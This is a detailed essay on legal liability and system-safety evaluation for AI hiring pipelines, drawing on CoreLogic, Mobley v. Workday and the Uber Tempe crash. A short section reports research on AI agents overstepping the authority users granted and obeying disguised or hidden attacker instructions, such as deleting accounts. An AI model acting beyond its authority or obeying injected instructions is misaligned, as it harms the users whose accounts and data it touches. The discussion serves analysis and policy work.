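Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, an advocacy group, sued CoreLogic in 2018. The federal Fair Housing Act prohibits refusing to rent a home, or acting to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" it, because of race or national origin. The prohibition can cover a practice that disproportionately harms one group without a legitimate justification. She argued that screening by criminal record did this to Hispanic applicants.

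The trial judge ruled that the Act did not apply to CoreLogic, because landlords made the decisions. The Second Circuit rejected that reasoning. It held that the words "otherwise make unavailable" concern the result of an action, and that the Act "does not exclude any class of defendants from its scope". Earlier cases had recognised that banks, local authorities and estate agents could be liable. A screening company can therefore be liable too, if it causes the refusal.

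CoreLogic won because the judges found that its conduct was not directly related to the refusal. The Fair Housing Act requires a "direct relation" between the defendant's conduct and the injury, so foreseeability is not enough. The Supreme Court had set this limit in an earlier case because the housing market is so connected to the rest of life that one violation can have effects almost anywhere. Liability therefore stops at the first step after the defendant's conduct. CoreLogic supplied a platform, and the refusal came only after WinnResidential had made a series of choices about how to use it.

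Arroyo replied that CoreLogic could have prevented the harm by leaving out old records and charges that never led to a conviction. The judges answered that federal law allowed CoreLogic to report those records, and that holding it liable for not withholding them would extend liability well past the first step. The ruling weakens the argument that a vendor must restrict what its customers do, at least as a duty under this Act.

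She also relied on the "cat's paw" theory from employment law, under which a company can be liable when a biased supervisor's report leads someone else to fire an employee. The judges held that the theory applies only when the person deciding is a mere conduit for someone else's bias. CoreLogic had supplied accurate information that matched WinnResidential's criteria and told the company to apply its own policies.

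### The government's opposing brief

The US government had urged the court to take a broader view of causation. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in November 2023, compared tenant screeners to home insurers. Courts had held that an insurer can make housing unavailable by refusing cover, because lenders require insurance. The insurer's refusal counts even though lenders could drop that requirement.

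The brief also disputed that landlords freely chose their criteria. They had to pick from 36 offence categories that CoreLogic had created, one of which combined vandalism with certain traffic accidents. A landlord that wanted to exclude vandals also had to exclude people involved in those accidents. CoreLogic marketed the tool as one that "relieves your staff from the burden of interpreting criminal search results".

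The government wanted the trial court to examine how often the landlord departed from CrimSAFE's recommendations, how other landlords used them and how CoreLogic advertised the product. This would essentially test reliance. The Second Circuit agreed with the government that the Act can cover screening companies, but on causation it gave most weight to what the landlord had the power to decide. In SCHUFA, by contrast, the Court of Justice asked how strongly lenders relied on the score in practice.

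### What the case does and doesn't cover

CrimSAFE checked records against chosen criteria. It did not learn a score from data, which limits how far the ruling extends to hiring models.

| What WinnResidential controlled | Who controls it with a learned hiring score |
|---|---|
| Which records counted, and how far back to look | Mostly the vendor, through training, with some influence from the employer |
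| Who saw the full report | The employer, but there may be no list of reasons to show |
| The message with the report and in any refusal letter | The employer or integrator |
| Whether a report led to refusal or further investigation | The employer, through the agent's settings |
| Whether to approve the application | The employer, or an agent following its settings |

The employer still controls the action but loses much of its control over the criteria. A court could still hold that the employer's cutoff breaks the causal link between the vendor and the rejection. But the court would have a harder time finding that any disparity came from the employer's own policy, or that the vendor had merely passed on accurate information.

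The case also shows the main objection to relying on whoever acts, which is that the actor may not know why it refused someone. The court treated the landlord, WinnResidential, as the party in control. But in its answer to the state complaint, WinnResidential denied knowing "the facts behind the criminal background findings", because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports.

Supporters can reply that WinnResidential caused this ignorance itself. CrimSAFE gave every new user full access by default, and WinnResidential switched it off for on-site staff. If the company had been required to read the record before refusing anyone, it would have found an unproven shoplifting charge against a man who now needed constant care. That duty would have worked because there was a record to read, but an employer that investigates a match score of 0.15 may find nothing it can check. Whether people or agents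 correct bad scores at all is a separate empirical question.

### Judging actions by intent and authority

If duties belong with whoever acts, it makes sense to test actions too. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that certification before release cannot work for agents, because nobody can predict what a system will do with a tool that doesn't exist yet. It proposed continuous evaluation in real use instead.

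Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, give a more formal argument. Harmful text is harmful because of what it contains, so a developer can train a model to refuse to write it. A command to delete a user's account contains nothing harmful. Whether it does harm depends on whether the user authorised the deletion and where the instruction came from. Li and Zhao call an action aligned if it meets three conditions:

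- **Competence:** the action accomplishes what the user really intended.
- **Restraint:** auth(a) ⊆ A, meaning that the authority the action uses falls within the authority A that the user granted.
- **Resistance:** the action doesn't obey an attacker, for example through an instruction hidden in a document.

Common safety tests check only whether a model refuses malicious requests and complies with benign ones. Suppose two agents complete the same harmless filing task, but one opens a single folder and the other opens the whole account. Both would pass, although only the first showed restraint. Similarly, a vendor's test of a scoring model gives the same results whether the customer's agent rejects low scorers automatically or refers them to a recruiter.

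In the paper, Li and Zhao make two claims that they regard as falsifiable. One is that safety training can make a model less safe. In their example, an undefended model refused a disguised request to delete an account, while a version trained to resist attacks carried out such requests 78% of the time. Defended models also failed at the first step on 47–77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. One solid example is enough to prove that training *can* backfire, but not to establish how often it does. The figures come from Li and Zhao's own studies, some written with colleagues.

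The other claim is that no training on inputs and outputs can make actions safe when the input omits the user's intent and the authority granted. Taken literally, this is close to a logical truth. If two employers give an agent identical inputs, but only one has authorised it to reject people without review, the agent will behave the same way for both, and that behaviour will be wrong for one of them.

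An employer can supply some of the missing information by writing its permissions into the agent's instructions, and a fair test would compare how often agents overstep with and without them. Li and Zhao report that agents stayed within the minimum necessary authority from start to finish on fewer than 15% of requests. This shows that overreach is common, but it doesn't rule out reducing it through training. In their own example, the undefended model refused the deletion without any outside check, which is also evidence against the strongest reading of their work. A model can learn what users usually permit, even if it will sometimes misjudge an unusual case.

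One proposed remedy is to put a separate check between the agent and its tools. The check holds a list of what the user has authorised, and allows, narrows or escalates each action. In hiring, it could stop an agent from sending any rejection that a recruiter hadn't approved. The employer and integrator would have to set it up, because they know what the agent is allowed to do.

However, the check would not catch a bad score. If the employer authorises rejections below 0.2 and a qualified applicant wrongly scores 0.15, the rejection is within the agent's authority and no attacker is involved. The rejection fails on competence if the employer's real intent was to interview qualified people, but the agent could not have known that. If the employer simply wants fewer interviews, the rejection passes all three conditions, because the framework measures loyalty to the user, who is the employer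 rather than the applicant.

### Professionals and the tools they use

Professional liability is a well-established example of this position, since doctors and lawyers answer for the tools they choose. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on harm caused by AI. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the taskforce concluded that professionals may be negligent if they choose an unsuitable model, while developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm downstream. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted earlier statements from the taskforce.

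The rule is especially strict in public healthcare. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes that NHS trusts using AI will have a non-delegable duty of care, which means they can't pass responsibility to a supplier.

Regulators have applied similar reasoning to public bodies. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) recounts the tax authority's defence that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for the result.

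Reed and colleagues nevertheless think that rules aimed only at users will fail. A bank or hospital is supposed to manage the risks in its AI, but suppliers may keep those risks confidential or be unaware of them. Some faults arise only when components from different suppliers interact. The user is then liable for risks it can neither understand nor control. It may also have a reason not to monitor carefully, since doing so creates evidence that it knew about a problem. Such an incentive would encourage ignorance like WinnResidential's "trust" in its reports.

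They think the regulated organisation that uses the AI should remain primarily responsible, because it governs the setting in which the AI acts, but that suppliers should answer for their contributions too. Microsoft, which supplies AI to many such organisations, funded the research.

A supporter of duties on whoever acts can reply that buyers are free to refuse tools they cannot check, and that vendors will have to disclose more if enough buyers refuse. There is some precedent in UK finance, where firms that outsource services must ensure that suppliers disclose important developments, cooperate with the regulator and give auditors access. Reed and colleagues report that these rules encouraged suppliers to offer special terms to financial firms. They expect more resistance from suppliers of AI agents, because it is harder to make promises about how an agent will behave.

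Refusing to use an AI tool can carry its own legal risk. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* lists inadequate due diligence among the taskforce's examples of possible negligence, which supports refusing a tool that nobody can check. But the same list includes failing to adopt AI tools that have become standard in the profession. Once most hospitals use a diagnostic model, a hospital that rejects it for lack of information might have to defend that choice in court.

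Employers can run some checks without the vendor's help. Privacy International found inconsistent scores by submitting identical CVs, and an employer could do the same before signing a contract. But many employers have too few applicants to detect a gap between groups. A fault in how the score and the agent interact will also not appear until the employer has connected the two.

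## The case for testing the whole pipeline and making one party answer for it

Connecting two sound components can create a fault that neither has on its own. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the result a component interaction accident, in which every part meets its requirements but the combination still causes a loss. She gave the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal. The onboard software registered the signals as a landing and shut down the descent engines too early, so the lander crashed. Neither the legs nor the software had failed in the engineering sense, because both met their specifications.

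A hiring pipeline can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the vendor designs its score to help recruiters choose which applications to read first, and the integrator builds an agent that rejects everyone below a cutoff. The vendor's tests show that the ranking is good, and the integrator's show that the agent applies the cutoff correctly. Once the employer connects the two, the agent rejects applicants based on a score that was only meant to set the reading order.

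Leveson distinguishes reliability from safety. A reliable part keeps meeting its specified requirements, while a safe system avoids unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably make chemicals while releasing toxins. A system with unreliable parts can still be safe if those parts fail harmlessly. For example, an agent that receives no score can pass the job application to a recruiter.

The same thing can happen between organisations. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew had filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow because the loading ramp could not reach the upper car deck at high spring tides. The first officer left the deck early to keep to the schedule, the man who normally closed the doors was asleep, and the captain had no indicator light to show whether the doors were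 closed. The car deck had no dividers, so incoming water could rush to one side. A sister ship had once made the same crossing safely with its doors open. The people responsible for the ship, the harbour and the timetable each made decisions that looked reasonable to them, and Leveson concluded that safety "must be controlled at the system level".

These cases show that such accidents happen, but not how often. Experiments that combine AI components, covered later, are better evidence on that.

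### From spacecraft to AI models

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied a similar argument to AI in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil. One of their examples was a phishing email, which may just tell someone about a deadline and ask them to click on a link. The malicious part is the linked web page, which is never given to the model, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that most defences against misuse have to sit outside the model, for example in email scanners.

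The essay is mainly about misuse, and it says its argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. It also says that studying models makes sense when the harm comes from people relying on wrong answers. A wrong hiring score is closer to that case than to phishing. The essay therefore supports testing the cutoff and the automatic rejection in context more than it supports leaving the score untested.

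In his reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that testing and aligning models was still useful, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

Safety engineers have since made this argument more forcefully. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responded to the *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts. Dobbe noted that the report recommended system-safety approaches in its body but left them out of its executive summary, and he accused the field of mistaking reliable models for safe ones. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) described two separate traditions. "Upstream" work looks for dangerous behaviour in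 a general-purpose model before anyone has chosen an application, while "downstream" work assesses a system where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads.

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) asks who decides what counts as safe. An international standard defines safety as freedom from risk that is intolerable by society's current values. Leading AI developers instead set their own thresholds and check their models against them. Singhal calls this security rather than safety, because it enforces the owner's policy around one component. He criticizes the largest AI developers, but the criticism also applies to a vendor that sets its own pass mark for a hiring score.

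### How effects build up along the chain

Neumann and Singh use the word "cascade" for the way components change one another's inputs and behaviour until the effects accumulate. They illustrate it with a hypothetical workplace support chatbot. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and a company database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late-night work. An outside classifier then flags a mental health crisis, which triggers a crisis plan. A language model from another developer writes a therapeutic reply to the supposed crisis, and the employee's remark about a stressful day becomes a formal report.

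This can happen even when every component works as specified. Suppose employees send the chatbot 10,000 messages, of which 100 reflect a real crisis. The classifier meets its specification, catching 90% of crises and wrongly flagging 5% of other messages. It flags 90 real crises and 495 messages from people who are not in crisis, so about 85% of the formal reports are mistaken. The same classifier might be acceptable if flagging a message only displayed a helpline number.

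The cascade also spans organisations. The employer controls the database, the vendor controls the classifier, and a third company trained the language model. A change by any of them can alter how the others' parts behave. Effects can also cancel out, for example if a cautious language model tones down an alarmist plan, so adding up the faults of each part would not predict the result either.

Neumann and Singh think that both common kinds of audit miss much of this. Model-only audits usually run a general-purpose model through benchmarks, or test one component, such as a safety filter, while holding everything else fixed. Such an audit would not include the late-night messages that made an ordinary remark look like an emergency. Black-box audits test the finished application by its outputs. Testers might find that too many employees ended up with reports, but would struggle to tell whether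 the database, the classifier or the crisis plan was the cause. They can also miss interactions they never thought to try.

They propose following the data through each handover, in addition to existing tests of models. For a hiring pipeline, that would mean checking who got an interview and recording the score, the cutoff, the agent's instructions and the action for each applicant.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

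The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, is an unusually well-documented failure of a pipeline like this. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit her at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system, and a backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the vehicle's perception and planning software did. The perception software worked like a scoring model, labelling each object the sensors detected. The planning software was the acting agent, predicting where objects would go and deciding whether to steer or brake.

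| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the same two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
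| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency, but the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the system discarded her earlier positions and predicted her path from the new label. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along it. Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the software did not predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk would cross.

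When the system finally detected an emergency, two design rules delayed and weakened its response. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so the software suppressed braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. The software also capped braking at 7 metres per second squared, although the car could have managed about 9 on that road. If braking at the cap could not prevent a crash, the system would not brake hard just to make the crash less severe. It relied on Vasquez to intervene, but sounded no alarm until the one-second delay was over. She had been looking down for five of the last six seconds.

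Uber had also set up the car to switch off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, its automatic braking avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but in a British research centre's track test, the same model of car also avoided the dummy or slowed down greatly.

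The perception software was wrong, so this was not a pure component interaction accident, but the wrong labels did not have to be fatal. After the crash, Uber made the system keep an object's history when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, phased out the braking delay and permitted hard braking to soften a collision. It also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's safety systems could stay on. Most of these changes reduced the danger of a wrong label rather than preventing one.

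Operating the whole system did not prevent the accident either. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its drivers had occasionally encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. An end-to-end evaluation has to deliberately include dangerous situations, and someone has to act on the results.

Legal responsibility fell mainly on Vasquez, the backup driver. Sheila Polk (2019), the county attorney who reviewed the case, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Meyer (2019) reported that the company settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer told the judge that Uber should share the blame, partly because it had put her in the car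 without a second employee.

The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Its remedy focused more on the company. It asked NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, to impose requirements on organisations that test automated driving systems (NHTSA, 2020). In Tempe that was Uber, not Volvo or the laser sensor's maker.

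### One party to answer for everything

End-to-end evaluation best fits a rule that whoever assembles and releases the pipeline answers for all of it. An integrator that sells a finished hiring product would answer to the rejected applicant even when the fault was in the vendor's score. If the employer buys a score and an agent separately and connects them, the employer is the assembler. Under this rule, unlike one that places the duties on whoever acts, an employer that uses a finished product as supplied would not carry the main responsibility.

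An employer can change a finished product by raising the cutoff. The rule would therefore have to require the integrator to state which settings it has tested. An employer that used other settings would have created a new pipeline and would answer for the result. Deciding who assembled a pipeline can be difficult. The European Commission has its own rule on combined systems.

The main argument for naming one party is that responsibility tends to disappear when many share it. Singhal calls this "the problem of many hands", a phrase from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. A rejected applicant who complains to the employer may hear that the score came from the vendor, while the vendor replies, as Talenteria did, that employers make the decisions. If one party is named, the applicant can take the complaint there, and the companies can argue about the cause afterwards.

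Shared liability can also give each company too little reason to test. Suppose a faulty pipeline will cause £90,000 of harm and an end-to-end evaluation costing £40,000 would catch the fault. If three companies each expect to pay a third of the damages, the evaluation would save any one of them only £30,000, so none will pay for it alone. A company that expects to pay all the damages will fund the evaluation, because it would save £90,000. The three could agree to split the cost, but they would have to negotiate a deal for each pipeline.

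A third argument is that blame otherwise tends to fall on the person nearest the accident. Singhal cites the idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator with limited control takes the blame for an automated system. Vasquez's case fits this idea only partly, because the NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

The DC-10 is a clearer example. When a cargo door opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario, in 1972, the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed it. Leveson recounts that the company tried to stop handlers from forcing the door but did not fix the design. In 1974, a cargo door opened on another DC-10 near Paris and 346 people died. A rule that made the manufacturer answer for the whole aircraft would have made it harder to blame the handler and leave the design unfixed.

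Still, system safety does not require a single responsible party. Several organisations could share control of safety at the system level, and Singhal would hold each one to account according to its knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor called responsibility for misuse "extremely messy" and did not propose an assembler rule. Having one company in charge is also not enough. In Tempe, Uber controlled nearly every relevant setting but had no adequate process for finding the risks.

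The rule also depends on the integrator being able to pay and to get information from its suppliers. An integrator can demand test results and compensation from a vendor by contract, but a small integrator may get neither from a large vendor. If the vendor then pays nothing for its mistakes, it has less reason to find them. NHS trusts face a similar problem because they cannot pass on their duty of care to the companies whose AI they use.

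### Finding the cause

Critics object that an end-to-end evaluation shows that something failed but not why. Neumann and Singh say the same of black-box audits. If qualified applicants are missing from the interview list, the integrator still has to find out whether the score, the cutoff or the agent excluded them.

Defenders can answer that the responsible party should have to keep records at each handover. After the Tempe crash, Uber gave investigators a detailed dataset and a playback of the sensor information, which let the NTSB reconstruct the labels and predictions to a fraction of a second. An integrator could similarly log each score and action and rerun a case with one component changed.

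This would be harder in a pipeline with several suppliers. Uber ran the driving system itself, but an integrator may have only the vendor's final score and no access to the version of the model that produced it. There may also be no single faulty part to find. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison between a salad, from which a cook can remove one ingredient, and a blended soup, which may taste wrong because of the combination. An evaluation that finds a serious problem is still reason enough to pause automatic rejections, even if it doesn't explain the problem.

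### The cost of testing every pipeline

Another objection is that every customer's pipeline is different, so the amount of testing multiplies. Five scoring models, four agents and six cutoffs can be combined into 120 pipelines, but there are only nine models and agents to test separately. Updating one scoring model would also make the results for 24 of those pipelines out of date.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) offer a partial reply in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, which answers the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect one another quickly. They agreed that nobody can usually predict every accident, but argued that engineers can start from the harm they want to prevent and design a safeguard that works for many causes, just as a ship carries lifeboats whatever might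 sink it. Engineers can also simplify the connections between parts, as air traffic control does by dividing the sky into sectors and limiting how controllers hand over aircraft.

In hiring, the harm is rejecting a qualified person whom nobody has considered. A recruiter could review a random sample of proposed rejections before the agent sends them. At the strict cutoff in the earlier example, the pipeline rejects 8,600 people, of whom 1,000 are qualified. A sample of 200 would contain about 23 qualified applicants, from which the employer could estimate that it was wrongly rejecting between 600 and 1,400 people. The employer can run this check without access to the model and repeat it after every update. The check relies on recruiters recognising qualified applicants from their applications, which they will sometimes get wrong.

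Safeguards of this kind work only for harms that someone has thought of. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) examines STAMP, Leveson's method for analysing accidents as failures of control, including control by managers and regulators. The paper does not settle how well the method will work for AI. It also warns that people may assume a system is safe because it passed a detailed analysis, even though the analysis is valid only within the boundaries the analysts set. A review of rejected applications, for instance, would miss qualified people who gave up before applying.

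### Pipelines that nobody assembled

The rule is hardest to apply when no company designed the whole chain. An AI agent may look for an outside service while it works and choose one its owner has never heard of. Neumann and Singh expect agents to build more supply chains this way, and note that testing single pathways will not be enough when several agents influence one another's choices.

Even when an agent chooses its own scoring service, a company released the agent and let it choose. That company could restrict the agent to services it has tested, or accept responsibility for whatever the agent picks. Having to accept that responsibility might be enough to make companies restrict their agents. The restriction would remove some of the flexibility that makes agents useful, but an agent that rejects job applicants has little need to find a new scoring service by itself.

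An assembled system can also become part of a larger one. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a design in which an AI system and the safety layer around it are checked together at the next level up. An integrator may thus answer for its hiring product, and a recruitment agency that builds the product into a larger service may answer for that whole service. The rule can still work as long as someone answers for the largest system.

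No single party assembles the whole system when harm arises across separate pipelines. For example, five employers that use the same score and cutoff may all reject the same qualified people. Each employer assembled only its own pipeline, and a rule that places every duty on the assembler would not require the vendor to compare results across its customers.

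## The case for dividing duties by contribution and control

A rule that divides the duties could require the vendor to compare results across all five employers and make each employer responsible for its own cutoff. Each company would then be responsible for the risk it adds, in proportion to what it knows, controls and could have prevented.

Much of the idea comes from Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh's *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023). They described AI systems as the joint product of several companies linked by flows of data, so the outcome depends on all of them. Each company can see only part of the chain, and they called the limit of its view the "accountability horizon".

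In 2026, Reed and colleagues proposed that the organisation using the AI remain primarily responsible, but that regulators also allocate responsibility to suppliers by "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity". They drew on a 2025 article by Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argued that accountability is coherent only when the same party has both knowledge and control. In a pipeline, one company often has the knowledge and another has the control. The vendor may know that its model handles career breaks badly, while the employer controls whether a low score leads to a rejection. A duty to pass on information is therefore central to this position, because it gives the knowledge to the company that can act on it.

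| Risk in the hiring pipeline | Who adds it | Duty that follows |
|---|---|---|
| The model marks down people who cared for a relative | Vendor | Test for the fault, retrain the model and warn customers |
| The cutoff rejects many qualified applicants | Employer | Justify the cutoff and review a sample of rejections |
| An update makes the agent depart from the rule | Integrator | Test each update and keep logs |
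| The agent rejects people on a score meant only for setting the reading order | Vendor, integrator and employer together | Unclear |

UK financial regulation already divides some duties in this way. Under rules introduced in 2025, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must assess itself and undergo a review by the regulator every year, and test how it would cope in various scenarios. Its customers keep their own duties. Reed and colleagues expect the major AI model suppliers to become candidates. A vendor of hiring scores would not, because the regime exists to prevent disruption rather than unfair refusals.

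### Mobley v. Workday

In *Mobley v. Workday*, US courts are working out how to divide responsibility for hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers that used its platform. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform since 2017 and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 am, less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he says, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

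The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. According to Law and the Workplace (2024), one gap was that he had not said whether the software screened applicants by the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or some combination, a distinction that became central to the case.

Mobley amended his complaint, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed most of his federal claims of indirect discrimination to proceed. The federal laws he relied on count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting candidates (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's software did this, because it recommended some people and rejected others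 instead of applying the employers' criteria by rote. Because Workday did not find candidates for employers, Lin dismissed his claim that it was an employment agency. She also dismissed his claim that it had discriminated intentionally.

She also explained which software companies would not be agents. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and filter out everyone over forty, then emails the rejections, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider is the employer's agent, because their programs do not take part in deciding whom to hire.

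The email comparison is particularly relevant when one company supplies the score and another supplies the agent that acts on it. An agent that checks the score against the employer's cutoff and sends a message is similar to Lin's email program, but one that also reads the CV and decides how much weight to give the score takes part in the decision. By this reasoning, an integrator could take on more legal responsibility just by releasing an update that gives its agent more discretion.

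Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically black colleges, and the employers don't know it does this. The employers have not discriminated intentionally, so if the law doesn't cover the vendor, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. The Court of Justice of the European Union worried about a similar gap in SCHUFA. Treating the vendor as an agent fills the gap without releasing employers, who, Lin wrote, cannot escape liability by delegating hiring to someone else.

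### The limits of the age collective

In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join Mobley's age claim as a collective, a group whose members must opt in. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom it "denied" an "employment recommendation". Lin defined this by three conditions:

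- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received the result, or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

The collective excludes applicants whom the software screened only on criteria the employer chose. Lin wrote that Workday would be no different from a spreadsheet in that case.

One of the tools in dispute, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it did not recommend anyone, since its software could not reject applicants without the employer's involvement. Lin answered that taking part in a decision includes more than automatic rejection, and that a "low" match could count as a denied recommendation. She left the parties to work out whether anything else below "strong"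 would count too.

Workday also objected to the size of the group, saying 1.1 billion applications had been rejected using its software during the period. Lin replied that allegations of widespread discrimination were not a reason to avoid telling people about the case. At this stage she was judging whether the allegations were plausible, and Workday could later present evidence that its tools did not work uniformly or that any disparity came from employers' preferences.

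### What Workday answers for, and what it has to reveal

Several 2026 rulings allowed most of the case to proceed. HR Dive reports that in March Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants. In July, a judge refused to let Workday appeal that issue immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The ruling closest to dividing duties came on 22 June 2026 and concerned California's employment discrimination law. Workday argued that its liability as an agent should depend on whether its customers were liable. Lin disagreed and held that a vendor is "directly liable" for its own part in the regulated activity (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). An applicant could therefore pursue the vendor without first proving a case against each employer.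 The claim can cover applicants outside California because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Workday denies the allegations. It told Reuters that its tools make no hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else" and that it tests its products rigorously (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

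The plaintiffs have not been able to see those tests. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood add in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that Workday did not waive the privilege by publishing a fact sheet that said it tested for bias.

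Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Yet some of the companies that the plaintiffs had subpoenaed told them to get the data from Workday. According to *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026), the court ruled in July that Workday did not possess the data even though it was on Workday's servers, because it was in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts stopped it from accessing freely.

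These rulings complicate the proposal to make vendors compare results across their customers. A vendor may process applications for thousands of employers but have no right to study those applications together, so the duty would have to come with a right of access to the data. Strydom, who advises employers in New Zealand, concludes that an employer can't rely on the vendor's tests to defend its own decisions and needs its own evidence. That is sensible advice for large employers, but many small ones have too few applicants to produce that evidence.

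Legislators could require vendors to disclose more than Beeler did, because she was applying the rules on what one side in a lawsuit must give the other. She upheld the privilege partly because Workday had not submitted its data to a regulator. A law that required vendors to file their bias tests with a regulator would remove that reason and make it harder to keep the results secret.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to deny class-action status for the race, sex, age and disability claims and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday said that the three disputed features were built by two companies and trained on different data, and that each customer chose whether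 to switch them on and how to configure them. The court will hear the class-action request on 9 March 2027 and has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

### Whose judgement decided the outcome?

The apparent conflict between *Mobley*, SCHUFA and CoreLogic is easier to resolve if one asks who made the judgement that decided the outcome.

| Case | Who made the judgement | How the customer used the result | Outcome for the vendor |
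|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | The vendor's scoring model | Lenders refused almost everyone with an insufficient score | Producing the score can be a decision in its own right |
| CoreLogic | The landlord, by choosing which records to search for | Its property manager refused the applicant after a match | Not liable for the refusal |
| *Mobley* | Workday's AI, according to the plaintiffs | Each employer chose how much weight to give it | Applicants can sue it as the employers' agent |

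In all three, the vendor is more exposed when its own model assesses the person, and the customer is more exposed when the software only applies a criterion the customer chose. CoreLogic's product resembled Lin's spreadsheet because it searched for the kinds of records the landlord had specified. SCHUFA's did not, because the lenders had no say in how it calculated a score.

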